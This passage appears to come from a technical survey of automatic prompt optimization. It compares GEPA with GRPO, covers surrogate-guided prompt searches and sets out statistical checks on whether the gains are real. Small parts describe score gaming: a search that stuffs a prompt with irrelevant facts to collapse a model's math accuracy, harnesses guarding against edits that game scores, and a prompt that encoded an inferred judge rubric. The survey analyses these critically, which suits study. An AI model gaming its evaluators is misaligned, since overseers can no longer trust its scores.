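The main comparison was with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's parameters instead of its prompt. GRPO has the model try each problem several times, 12 in these experiments, and compares the attempts' scores. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts per task. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, averaging 3,936.

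They ran GRPO only on Qwen3 8B. The table gives the test scores for that model, including those of MIPROv2, a prompt search method explained in "Search guided by a surrogate model".

| Task | Seed | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: answering questions from Wikipedia | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer: finding articles to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| IFBench: following exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
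| PUPA: answering without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math: mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO by 5.9 points on average. Nearly all of this came from the two Wikipedia tasks, where it led by 19.0 and 13.7 points. On the other four, its average lead was 0.7 points, and GRPO did clearly better on AIME. The feedback on the Wikipedia tasks may partly explain GEPA's lead there, since it listed the missing documents for GEPA's proposer model, while GRPO learned only from scores. But MIPROv2 also relied on scores and still beat GRPO easily on both tasks, so changing the prompts may have suited these systems better than this amount of GRPO training.

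Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts. This figure comes from IFBench, where the search used 3,593 rollouts in total but found its best prompt after 678. A developer would not have known at that point that no better prompt would follow. GRPO also finished below the untrained model on this task, so the ratio compares GEPA with a training run that did not improve the model. Over all six tasks, GEPA's full rollout budget was about a sixth of GRPO's, which is still a large saving. GEPA reached GRPO's best validation score within 243 to 1,179 rollouts, depending on the task.

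GRPO might have improved more with further training, since some projects use hundreds of thousands of rollouts. It also trained only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory, but training all the parameters left a similar gap in a separate test on a simpler version of HoVer.

### GEPA compared with other prompt searches

GEPA's average lead over MIPROv2 was 7.0 percentage points with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 Mini. In the abstract of the conference version, Agrawal and colleagues report a lead of more than 10 points, but that is true only of individual tasks. Their example is a 12-point lead on AIME-2025 with Qwen3 8B, and more than 7 of those points come from MIPROv2 making the seed prompt worse. The test has only 30 different problems, each run five times.

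With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 with the seed prompts to 65.2, compared with 59.1 for TextGrad and 58.7 for MIPROv2. All three searches had roughly the same number of rollouts, and GEPA's runs on the six tasks cost $86 in total. The prompts that GEPA found using only Qwen3 8B averaged 62.0 on GPT-4.1 Mini. At least some of the seed prompts were single sentences, which left plenty of room for improvement. The section "Checking that the gain is real" covers tests of GEPA by other groups.

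Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for additions to a prompt that would lower the score. The additions could be irrelevant facts but had to preserve the task and the required answer format. The resulting prompt included the facts that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. With it, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer. The same method can therefore find weaknesses in a prompt before users do.

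### Longer prompts and whole agent programs

Repeated rewriting tends to make prompts longer because each round adds rules and exceptions. *ESPO* calls this prompt bloat. It argues that GEPA uses too few errors at a time, and replaces the evolutionary loop with a broader diagnosis of errors, several ways of proposing changes and a more careful choice among the results. Starting from a deliberately weak seed, ESPO averaged 74.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.9% for GEPA, and its prompts were 47% shorter. Agrawal and colleagues described GEPA's prompts as short, but they were comparing them with MIPROv2's, which include worked demonstrations.

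SkillOpt limits growth more directly. As Giummarra and colleagues explain, it improves a skill document, which is a file of instructions placed before the model's input. Each step allows only a fixed number of additions, deletions and replacements, and the search keeps these edits only if the validation score rises.

The original version of GEPA changes the prompts of an AI system but not the program that connects the calls. Newer searches rewrite the program too. An extension on GEPA's project page can change which calls a DSPy program makes and in what order, and it raised accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from 67% to 93%. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal and Lee, 2026) applies the same kind of search to any text that a program can score. It redesigned an agent built on Google's Gemini Flash model, raising accuracy on the ARC-AGI puzzles from 32.5% to 89.5%. In three areas, written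 diagnostic feedback led to faster progress and much better final results than scores alone, which supports the case for showing the proposer model what went wrong.

Other projects evolve an agent's harness, the code that decides what the model sees and which tools it can use. Code can be changed in more ways than a prompt can, including more ways that game the score. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) instructs its proposer model not to "hardcode shortcuts that game search-set scores". Before the model writes an edit, *RobustSGPO* (2026) sets which parts of the harness the edit may change, and then enforces that limit.

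## Search guided by a surrogate model

An evolutionary search has to run every new prompt to judge it. EvoPrompt's default settings take about 22,000 rollouts, which may be practical when a program checks the answers but not when people do. *A Sequential Optimal Learning Approach to Automated Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Moazeni and Klabjan, 2025) gives the example of medical research, where professionals may have to spend a lot of time on each prompt. A surrogate model uses the scores collected so far to predict how well untested prompts would do, so the search can test only the most promising ones.

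### Predicting a score and its uncertainty

The usual method is Bayesian optimization. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (2026) describes it as a loop. The search fits a surrogate to the results so far, uses an acquisition rule to choose the next candidate, tests that candidate, and fits the surrogate again. The surrogate is often a Gaussian process, which treats the scores of all prompts as normally distributed and correlated, with a higher correlation between similar prompts. A function called the kernel measures the similarity. For an untested prompt $p$, the predicted score and its variance are

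$$\mu(p) = \mathbf{k}^{\top}(K + \eta^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{h}, \qquad \sigma^2(p) = k(p,p) - \mathbf{k}^{\top}(K + \eta^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ lists the scores so far, each minus the average score expected in advance. The vector $\mathbf{k}$ holds the similarity of $p$ to each tested prompt, $K$ holds the similarities among the tested prompts, and $\eta^2$ is the variance of the noise in a score.

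Suppose the surrogate initially predicts 60% for every prompt, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the first prompt tested scores 70%. If we ignore noise, the surrogate now predicts 68% for a candidate whose score has a correlation of 0.8 with the tested prompt's, with a standard deviation of 6 points. For a candidate with a correlation of 0.1, it predicts 61%, and the standard deviation is still almost 10 points.

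Testing the similar candidate would be exploitation, because it relies on results the search already has, while testing the dissimilar one would be exploration, because its score is very uncertain. The choice depends on the acquisition rule. Expected improvement, a common rule, averages the amount by which a candidate might beat the best score so far, counting a worse score as zero. It is 1.5 points for the similar candidate and 1.0 for the dissimilar one, so this rule selects the similar candidate. The upper confidence bound, which *DRO-InstructZero* (2025) writes as $\mu(p) + \beta\sigma(p)$, depends on the weight $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, it is 80.0 for the similar candidate and 80.9 for the dissimilar one, so this rule selects the dissimilar candidate.

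ProTeGi's bandit rule also gives each candidate a bonus for uncertainty, but the bonus depends only on how often the search has tested that candidate. A Gaussian process can also use test results from similar candidates.

### InstructZero

To compare prompts, a Gaussian process needs each one as a list of numbers, preferably a short list. Schneider and colleagues point out that Gaussian processes struggle with long ones, and even BERT represents a text with 768 numbers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *InstructZero*, search over lists of only ten:

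1. The search picks ten numbers and multiplies them by a fixed random matrix, which turns them into a soft prompt for Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters.
2. Vicuna receives the soft prompt with five input-output pairs and writes an instruction in ordinary words.
3. ChatGPT, the task model, follows the instruction on 20 validation examples.
4. The search updates the Gaussian process with the score and picks the next ten numbers by expected improvement. In practice, it picks 25 such lists at a time.

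ChatGPT never receives the soft prompt, so the method works through an API. But two nearby soft prompts can lead Vicuna to write quite different instructions. Chen and colleagues therefore use a kernel that takes the instructions into account:

$$k(p_i, p_j) = \mathbf{l}_i^{\top} L^{-1} S L^{-1} \mathbf{l}_j.$$

The matrix $S$ records how similar ChatGPT's answers were under each pair of tested instructions, $L$ records how close the tested soft prompts are to one another, and $\mathbf{l}_i$ records how close $p_i$ is to each of them. For two tested soft prompts, the formula gives exactly their entry in $S$. For untested ones, it extrapolates from how close they are to the tested ones.

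One search looked for an instruction to name the stronger of two animals. In the first of three consecutive rounds, the best instruction was to find the most dangerous animal in the zoo, which scored 65%. In the second, it was to find out which of two animals is stronger, which scored 80%. In the third, the best instruction described entering "a animal and a animal into the system", which would then output the stronger one, and it scored 100%. There were 20 validation examples, so the three instructions got 13, 16 and 20 right. Each score was also the best of a batch, so luck probably accounts for some of the rise.

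Chen and colleagues report that InstructZero matched or beat both APE and a random choice of soft prompts on all 32 of their tasks. The random choice is the more useful comparison because it used the same models and the same number of soft prompts as InstructZero. The advantage over APE was less consistent when Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) reran both methods for *Use Your INSTINCT*. APE did better on 7 of their 20 harder tasks. InstructZero averaged 59% over three runs on listing the letters of a word, a task on which Chen and colleagues had reported 100%.

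### INSTINCT

Lin and colleagues also found that different soft prompts often make Vicuna write the same instruction. If those soft prompts are far apart, a Gaussian process may treat an untested one as new, and the search may waste a test on it. InstructZero's kernel can account for such duplicates only after the search has tested them.

INSTINCT still uses Vicuna to write the final instruction, but replaces the Gaussian process with a small neural network. The network's input is Vicuna's hidden representation, the internal numbers Vicuna has computed after reading the soft prompt and examples. Soft prompts that lead to the same instruction have similar hidden representations, even when the soft prompts are far apart. The search tests the soft prompt with the highest sum of predicted score and weighted uncertainty. It chooses from a fixed list of soft prompts spread evenly over the space,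 so it needs to compute each hidden representation only once.

INSTINCT tested 40 random soft prompts and then 125 chosen ones. It had the best score, sometimes tied, on 11 of the 20 harder tasks. Its average rank among five methods was 2.1, narrowly ahead of EvoPrompt (2.25) and well ahead of InstructZero (3.2) and APE (3.8). However, it scored only 10% on finding the second letter of a word, compared with 75% for APE. Adding one worked example to every instruction during the search raised its score to 46%.

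The 165 tests cover a single search. Lin and colleagues also tried nine combinations of settings for both INSTINCT and InstructZero and used the validation set to choose among them. A developer who did the same would have to pay for those searches too.

### ZOPO

Hu, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization*, question whether a search should explore the whole space of prompts. They scored 300 random prompts on each of several tasks and found that nearly perfect prompts were rare but fairly good ones were common. Their method, ZOPO, therefore moves from one prompt to a better one nearby.

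Before the search, a language model writes a pool of prompts, and an embedding model turns each into a list of numbers $z$. The search fits a Gaussian process to the scores of tested prompts near the current one. The slope of the fitted surface gives an estimated gradient $\mu_t$, and the search moves to

$$z_{t+1} = \operatorname{Proj}\big(z_t + \eta_t\,\mu_t(z_t)\big),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size and Proj picks the nearest prompt in the pool. PEZ also takes a step and then projects, but it needs the model's true gradients and lands on single tokens. ZOPO needs only scores and always lands on a complete prompt that a model has already written. If its estimates have been uncertain for several steps, it tests some neighbouring prompts before moving on.

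With the same limit of 165 tests, ZOPO was best or tied for best on 14 of the 20 tasks when Vicuna wrote the pool, but it scored only 26% on the second-letter task. Hu and colleagues then had ChatGPT write the pool and used a different embedding model. The second-letter score rose to 97%, but the score on rhymes fell from 100% to 61%. Because the pool's writer and the embedding model changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. A search can only return prompts in its pool, so ChatGPT's pool had better prompts for the second-letter task, the first search missed good prompts in Vicuna's pool, or both.

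### MIPROv2

MIPROv2 also works from prepared texts, but it can choose an instruction and a set of demonstrations for every call in a multi-step program. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, describe the original version, MIPRO:

1. It runs the program on training examples and keeps the records of successful runs. The inputs and outputs of each call in those runs become possible demonstrations for that call.
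2. A proposer model writes several instructions for each call, using a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some of the demonstrations.
3. A surrogate picks a combination of instructions and demonstrations, and the program runs with it on a small random batch of examples.
4. Every few rounds, the search runs the combination with the best average so far on the full training set. In the end it returns the best combination that has had a full test.

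The surrogate is a tree-structured Parzen estimator. It divides the combinations tested so far into a better group and a worse group, and favours options that are relatively more common in the better one, rather than predicting a score directly. Suppose the search has tested 20 combinations and puts five in the better group. An instruction that appears in three of those five and three of the other 15 has rates of 60% and 20%, a ratio of 3. One that appears in one of the five and six of the 15 has a ratio of 0.5. The actual estimator smooths these rates so that one bad result doesn't rule out an option, and the version in MIPRO also models how choices work together.

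Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write instructions for Llama 3 8B. The table shows average test scores over five runs.

| Task | Seed | Instructions only | Demonstrations only (random search) | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with nested negation | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Questions from Wikipedia | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| The same, with special format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
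| Finding articles to check a claim | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Classifying irises | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| The same, with a misspelled label | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Diagnosing heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Demonstrations usually helped more than instructions. The main exception was a task whose answers had to follow different format rules for people, dates and places, since a few examples can't cover every rule. One seed prompt asked for "versicolour" instead of "versicolor", originally by accident, and the search for instructions helped to correct it.

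These results are stronger evidence for the value of demonstrations than for the value of the surrogate. On three tasks, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared random and surrogate-guided searches for demonstrations. The surrogate-guided search scored 2.0 points higher on the logic puzzles and 0.4 points higher on each of the two Wikipedia tasks, where the difference was not statistically significant. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also acknowledge that the search can only combine existing proposals and can't use what it learns to write better ones. GEPA can do this, which may help explain its lead over MIPROv2 in the comparisons described earlier.

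### Choosing from a fixed pool

If a pool of prompts already exists, the search can also save rollouts by dropping bad prompts early. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) treat this as a bandit problem in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*. They argue that ProTeGi's bandit rule is the wrong one because it optimizes for high scores during the search, while a developer cares only about the prompt chosen at the end.

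Their framework, TRIPLE, includes sequential halving, which splits the budget into equal phases, runs every remaining prompt equally often in each phase, and then drops the worse half. With 30 prompts and 150 rollouts, there are five phases of 30 rollouts. All 30 prompts run on one example, the surviving 15 on two more, the next eight on about four, the next four on about seven, and the last two on 15. The first cut drops half the prompts after only one example each, so it must remove many good ones. *BudgetAPO*, the method in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, instead estimates the noise on each task before the search and uses that estimate to set the same number of examples for every candidate.

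Sequential halving still beat equal testing by about 15% on average with GPT-3.5 on 12 tasks, because equal testing tries each prompt on only five examples. Two other versions of TRIPLE also use embeddings. One groups similar prompts and finds the best group before looking for the best prompt within it. The other fits a model that predicts scores from embeddings, so it can choose among 150 prompts with only 100 rollouts. The gains shrank as the budget grew, and Shi and colleagues found that all the methods did about equally well at an average of 30 rollouts per prompt.

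Schneider and colleagues' HbBoPs combines early stopping with a surrogate. The surrogate is a Gaussian process that uses separate embeddings for the instruction and the demonstrations, which a small network compresses into ten numbers useful for predicting the score. MIPROv2's surrogate receives only index numbers, such as instruction 3 and demonstration set 7, so a good result for one instruction can't raise its estimate for another with similar wording. For early stopping, HbBoPs uses Hyperband, which runs several rounds of halving with different numbers of prompts and examples to protect against a bad choice of either number.

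They tested these methods on pools of 250 prompts, made by pairing five instructions with 50 sets of demonstrations, with enough rollouts to test 25 prompts in full. The table gives the average test error over ten tasks and three models, scaled so that the best prompt in the pool scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

| Method | Surrogate | Early stopping | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | No | No | 0.214 |
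| MIPROv2 | Yes | No | 0.198 |
| TRIPLE, sequential halving | No | Yes | 0.159 |
| HbBoPs | Yes | Yes | 0.150 |

Early stopping seems to have helped much more than the surrogate. With a quarter of the budget, HbBoPs had a median test error 4% to 7% lower than TRIPLE's, depending on the model. The median difference was practically zero for all three models with the full budget.

### Prompts described by features

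The surrogates so far use numbers that mean little to a person, such as embeddings. Wang and colleagues describe a prompt by choices that a person can read:

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Template | 4 ways of asking for an instruction |
| Demonstrations | 20 sets of five input-output pairs |
| Roles | 9 pairs, such as professor and PhD student, or coach and athlete |
| Paraphrasing | Yes or no |
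| Description | 19 options, such as clear, technical, friendly, rude or none |

These options allow 27,360 combinations. The search represents each combination as a vector $x$ of zeros and ones, with a one for every chosen option. Linear constraints determine which combinations it may consider, so it does not need a list of all the permitted prompts. For example, the four entries for the template must add up to 1, so that the search chooses exactly one template. A developer could add $x_{\text{rude}} + x_{\text{coach}} \le 1$ to forbid a rude tone with the coach and athlete, or $x_a \le x_b$ to allow option $a$ only together with option $b$.

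The surrogate is a regression on the logit of accuracy. If $u$ is the share of correct answers, then

$$\operatorname{logit}(u) = \log\frac{u}{1-u} = \theta^{\top}x + \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta$ holds one coefficient per option and $\varepsilon$ is noise. An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, and 80% has a logit of 1.39. Working with logits keeps every predicted accuracy between 0 and 100%. The regression is Bayesian, so it starts with a probability distribution for the coefficients and revises it after each test. With $\theta_n$ as the current estimate and $\Sigma_n$ as the matrix that describes its uncertainty, the new estimate is

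$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + \frac{r_n}{v_n}\,\Sigma_n x_n, \qquad v_n = 1 + x_n^{\top}\Sigma_n x_n + x_n^{\top}\Sigma_\Theta x_n.$$

Here $r_n$ is the observed logit minus the predicted one. $\Sigma_\Theta$ allows for extra random variation in the effects of the options.

### One update by hand

Suppose all coefficients start at zero, $\Sigma_n$ is the identity matrix and $\Sigma_\Theta$ is zero. The surrogate then predicts 50% for every prompt. The search tests a prompt with two options, say a formal tone and template 1, and it scores 80%. Since $x_n^{\top}x_n = 2$, each of the two coefficients becomes

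$$\frac{1.386}{1 + 2} \approx 0.46.$$

The regression now predicts a logit of 0.46, or an accuracy of about 61%, for an untested prompt with a formal tone and a different template. It predicts about 72% for the tested prompt, below the measured 80%, because it treats part of the good result as noise.

The update also changes the uncertainty, and the errors in the two coefficients become negatively correlated. If the coefficient for the formal tone is too high, the one for template 1 is probably too low. Suppose the search next tests the formal tone with template 2 and gets 50%. The coefficient for the formal tone falls from 0.46 to 0.35, and the coefficient for template 2 becomes −0.17. The coefficient for template 1 rises from 0.46 to 0.52, even though the second test did not include it.

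### The Knowledge-Gradient rule

To choose the next test, Wang and colleagues use the Knowledge-Gradient rule. It selects the prompt $x$ with the largest value of

$$\nu_x = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{y}\,\theta_{n+1}^{\top}y \;\Big|\; \text{test } x\Big] - \max_{y}\,\theta_n^{\top}y,$$

where $y$ ranges over all permitted prompts. This is the expected rise in the best predicted logit after one more test. If the same prompt would come out on top whatever the result, the test is worth nothing. Expected improvement counts only the chance that the tested prompt itself turns out to be the new best. The Knowledge-Gradient rule also counts what the test would reveal about other prompts, so it may choose a prompt with a mediocre prediction if the result would help to settle which template is best.

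Calculating $\nu_x$ for every prompt would take too long when there are many features. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the possible test results with a small set of representative values and use integer optimization to find the best $x$ under the constraints.

### Results within 30 tests

They used GPT-3.5 on 13 of the 24 instruction-induction tasks described earlier. Each search could test 30 prompts on up to 100 validation examples each, and they repeated every search 20 times.

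| Method | 10 tests | 20 tests | 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with Knowledge-Gradient | 0.580 | 0.617 | 0.628 |
| Features with Thompson sampling | 0.570 | 0.593 | 0.595 |
| EvoPrompt | 0.563 | 0.578 | 0.590 |
| Features, always testing the best prediction | 0.549 | 0.576 | 0.575 |
| TRIPLE | 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.561 |

Thompson sampling draws one random set of coefficients from the current distribution and tests the prompt that would be best if those coefficients were correct. With this rule, the feature-based search did about as well as EvoPrompt, so most of the 3.8-point lead over EvoPrompt after 30 tests seems to come from the Knowledge-Gradient rule rather than from the features alone.

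The comparison favors the new method in some ways. EvoPrompt kept a population of ten, so 30 tests allowed only two generations after the first. TRIPLE had a pool of 30 prompts and enough rollouts to run each one on the whole validation set. With that many rollouts, its selection method could hardly have been the problem, so the pool probably contained few good prompts. Wang and colleagues also picked tasks on which the default template scored below 80% and results varied a lot. The Knowledge-Gradient rule helped most where scores were most sensitive to the features. On two easier tasks, finding antonyms and making sentences formal, always testing the prompt with the best predicted score did very slightly better.

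### Open wording or a fixed list of features

These methods differ in what they search and in where the final words come from:

| Method | What it searches | Who writes the final words |
|---|---|---|
| InstructZero | Ten numbers that determine a soft prompt | Vicuna, during the search |
| INSTINCT | A fixed list of soft prompts | Vicuna, during the search |
| ZOPO | The embeddings of a pool of prompts | Vicuna or ChatGPT, before the search |
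| MIPROv2 | Combinations of instructions and demonstrations | The proposer model writes instructions before the search; demonstrations come from successful runs |
| TRIPLE | A pool of prompts | Whoever made the pool |
| Wang and colleagues' search | Combinations of features | GPT-3.5, from a request built from the features |

When a free-text generator writes the prompts, as in InstructZero, the search can find wording that nobody planned, but the developer can't directly control that wording or explain it from the ten numbers. Features are easier to inspect, and a developer can forbid a combination of them before the search starts. Their coefficients also suggest which choices helped, although the regression in Wang and colleagues' experiments adds up separate effects, so it would miss a tone that works only with one template.

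A feature list can leave out the best wording. For the online shop, it might include the tone, the order of the categories and the number of examples, but not the rule about refunds on lost parcels. Adding features makes this less likely. On the two tasks where the Knowledge-Gradient rule had its largest lead, Wang and colleagues found that the search did worse when it could choose only the demonstrations.

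Their features do not fully determine the wording either, because GPT-3.5 writes the instruction and may paraphrase. To control every word, a developer would have to make each feature insert approved text directly, as in the menu of prompt components that Xie and colleagues tested. The section "Keeping the search within bounds" covers other ways to restrict edits.

Among more recent work, *DRO-InstructZero* adapts InstructZero to search for prompts that still work well when the mix of inputs changes. *PRESTO* (2025) also optimizes instructions for black-box models, and *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) applies Bayesian optimization to system prompts, using a representation that is not fixed in advance. A language model can also serve as the surrogate. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* describes LLAMBO, which states an optimization problem in words and has a language model predict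 scores and suggest candidates. LLAMBO has so far been used mainly to choose settings for machine-learning programs.

A surrogate can also be used in a search that keeps generating new prompts instead of choosing from a fixed list, as Schneider and colleagues suggest for HbBoPs. In the shop's case, the proposer model could keep writing rules from the errors, and the staff could use the surrogate to choose which of the new prompts to test.

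## Checking that the gain is real

After the search, the online shop ran the winning prompt on 100 test messages. This showed how accurate the new prompt is, but not how much the search helped, because nobody ran the seed prompt on those messages. The seed prompt's score of 35 out of 50 on the validation set came from different messages. To measure the gain, the shop needs to run both prompts on the same unseen messages on the same day, and count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Ideally it would also repeat the search, since a second search may return a much better or worse prompt.

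### Answers that change in both directions

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, use the word recovery for an example that the old prompt got wrong and the new one gets right, and regression for the opposite. With $R$ recoveries and $G$ regressions,

$$\text{net change} = R - G, \qquad \text{churn} = R + G.$$

In their example, one rewrite corrects two answers and breaks none, while another corrects ten and breaks eight. Both add a net two correct answers, but the churn is 2 for the first and 18 for the second. With the second rewrite, eight inputs that used to work now fail, which matters if customers were relying on them.

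Churn also affects how convincing a gain is. If the new prompt is really no better than the old one, each changed answer is equally likely to be a recovery or a regression. Suppose the shop's seed gets 70 of 100 test messages right and the new prompt gets 78. If that 8-point gain comes from 9 recoveries and 1 regression, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. If it comes from 14 recoveries and 6 regressions, the probability is about 12%. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

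Mitra and Mahmud ran searches on five benchmarks, using GPT-5 as the proposer model and two smaller OpenAI models as task models. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, for five of their nine combinations of benchmark and model.

| Task and task model | Validation gain | Test gain | Recoveries | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting private data, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |
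| Following exact instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 |
| Recognizing hearsay evidence, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Recognizing hearsay evidence, GPT-4o mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |

In the last row, the outcome changed on 17 of the 49 test examples, more than a third, although the net loss was only one correct answer. By McNemar's test, only the top two rows show a gain that chance would rarely produce. None of the four combinations left out of the table shows such a gain.

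Across the 17 searches that returned an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples. Twelve of those searches raised the validation score, but three of the twelve lowered the test score by one example. The proposer model also received the validation examples as feedback, so selection by luck may not be the only reason the validation gain was larger. In a separate experiment on hearsay, Mitra and Mahmud gave the proposer model the test examples too. Accuracy on those examples with the final prompt was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them from the proposer.

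They also tried to reduce churn by telling the proposer model which answers its last rewrite had fixed or broken. Churn fell from 5.2 to 3.1 of the 25 training examples per round, and the net gain stayed about the same. But test accuracy fell by more than five points with or without this information, so low churn doesn't mean a prompt is good.

### Noise, changing services and unlucky searches

Some outcomes change between runs even when the prompt stays the same. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following tasks, one outcome changed, while ten changed when they used an edited prompt with the same model. Two runs of a single prompt solved 4 and 3 of 30 competition mathematics problems.

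The service can also change between measurements. In Yang and Li's *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026), one prompt scored 0.87 and 0.89 on graduate-level science questions, but 0.65 two days later, with 74 questions scoring lower and 6 higher. The original behaviour later came back, so the provider had probably changed something temporarily. During outages, a company that resells access to models also answered some of Yang and Li's requests with a different model from the one they had asked for, which they caught by checking the model name returned with each answer. A developer who had measured the seed prompt before such a change and the new prompt after it would have wrongly blamed the new prompt for the lower score.

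Repeating the search also matters. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) ran versions of the same search several times on hard arithmetic problems. With three candidate prompts per round, the final prompts averaged 39%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With five, the average rose to 56%, but the standard deviation rose to 17.5 points. That last figure is very rough because it comes from only three searches, but it suggests that a single search could have produced a score far from the average.

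Yang and Li saw some searches collapse on a financial analysis task. The seed scored about 0.67, but three of five repeated searches returned prompts that scored between 0.13 and 0.14, and the other two returned prompts that scored about 0.57. In their abstract, they blame unconstrained search, but these collapses happened in their own method, which first changes the seed according to rules about the model's strengths and weaknesses. They report no such collapse for GEPA or ESPO, and their own method did not collapse in any of 12 runs that started from the unchanged seed.

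### Searches with little to gain

Yang and Li's main result is that searches hardly helped strong reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They tested GEPA, ESPO and two versions of their own search, which switches components of a prompt on and off. They used Qwen3.8-flash as the task model, on financial analysis, extracting data from contracts, and mathematics. None of the searches produced a significant gain. GEPA, for example, changed the score on financial analysis by 0.002, while repeated runs of the same prompt on the same day differed by up to 0.007.

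These tests were small. By default, each search had 5 training examples, 8 validation examples and a very small budget, and the final comparison used 20 examples. Twenty examples are enough to show a large drop in score, but too few to rule out a gain of a few points on the task in general. A larger search might also have found a better prompt. Some benchmarks left no room for improvement. The model solved all 60 problems in a set from the AIME mathematics competition, so no prompt could have raised its score.

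More useful, perhaps, is their division of headroom into three types, according to why the model fails:

- Knowledge headroom exists when the model lacks facts or abilities. On 190 graduate-level science questions, GEPA went through 28 rounds without accepting a single candidate. On a harder set of expert questions, its proposer model wrote down rules about chemical notation and physics, but the prompts did no better on new questions.
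- Physical headroom exists when the answer or the input does not fit. When Yang and Li limited the model's output to 150 tokens, its score fell to 0.15, and none of six ways of choosing a prompt raised it.
- Protocol headroom exists when the model could do the task but misreads the instructions or gives the answer in the wrong form.

They conclude that a search can use only protocol headroom. This seems too strict when the model lacks knowledge. The shop's rule about refunds on lost parcels was company policy that no model could have known, and one sentence in the prompt supplied it. But a prompt can't supply a different missing fact for every question, as the science benchmarks would require.

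Their experiments on real models also show the limits of search more clearly than its success with protocol errors. Giummarra and colleagues provide better evidence of that success. GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek V4 Flash told the model to output only the final answer, prefer exact values to decimals and write multiple-choice answers in a particular form. Accuracy on 250 competition mathematics problems rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. They attribute the gain mainly to the form of the answers, since the scoring program had rejected some that were nearly right.

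### A prompt that included the judge's rules

Yang and Li found one large exception to their null result. Their own search had found no improvement on financial analysis with Qwen3.8-flash, but GEPA raised the score on that task with GPT-6 as the task model. The seed prompt scored 0.7039. They give two scores for the new prompt, 0.8914 and 0.8441, without explaining the difference. Their reported gain of 0.14 matches the lower score.

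The new prompt included a list of style rules. They required a summary that followed one of two templates, named the metrics that had to appear, and warned that violations would score zero. Nobody had given the proposer model the judge's rubric (the criteria that the scoring program applied), but the model had inferred several of the rules from the feedback on failed examples, which showed a separate score for each criterion.

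When Yang and Li then removed the style rules, the score fell from 0.8441 to 0.8092, so the rules accounted for about 0.035 of the gain. The rest of the prompt, which explained the order of the calculations and some accounting terms, accounted for about 0.105. This split is approximate because it comes from a single prompt from a single search. ESPO, which adopts a new prompt only if it passes a stricter test, kept the seed prompt on the same task.

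The 0.035 gain is real if the people who read the summaries need the format the rubric requires, in which case the instruction belonged in the prompt from the start. If the rubric requires that format only because a fixed template is easy to check, the higher score doesn't help those readers. A developer can test any suspicious passage the same way, by deleting it, scoring the prompt again, and asking whether the change in the output would matter to users.

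### Gains that held up on new examples

The best evidence for a real gain comes from *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. The agent uses GPT-5.4, a capable model from 2026, to search a collection of documents and write reports with citations. A report scores zero if its answer is wrong. Otherwise its score depends mostly on whether the links work, whether the cited pages are relevant, and whether they support the claims. GEPA raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107), on 500 test tasks that shared no topics with the examples used in the prompt search.

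Scores rose on 287 tasks, fell on 147 and stayed the same on 66. Some of the worst losses came from a rule to put the answer first, which occasionally made the agent commit to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged. Two further searches gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the same test tasks. A judge model from a different company also preferred the new prompt, but that comparison covered only 12 tasks.

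The first search had reported a gain of 0.202 on the 24 validation tasks, more than twice the real gain. Luck in choosing among candidates on so few tasks, with a noisy judge, explains the difference better than memorization does. Almost half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, but the prompt gained only 0.090 on those questions, about as much as on new topics.

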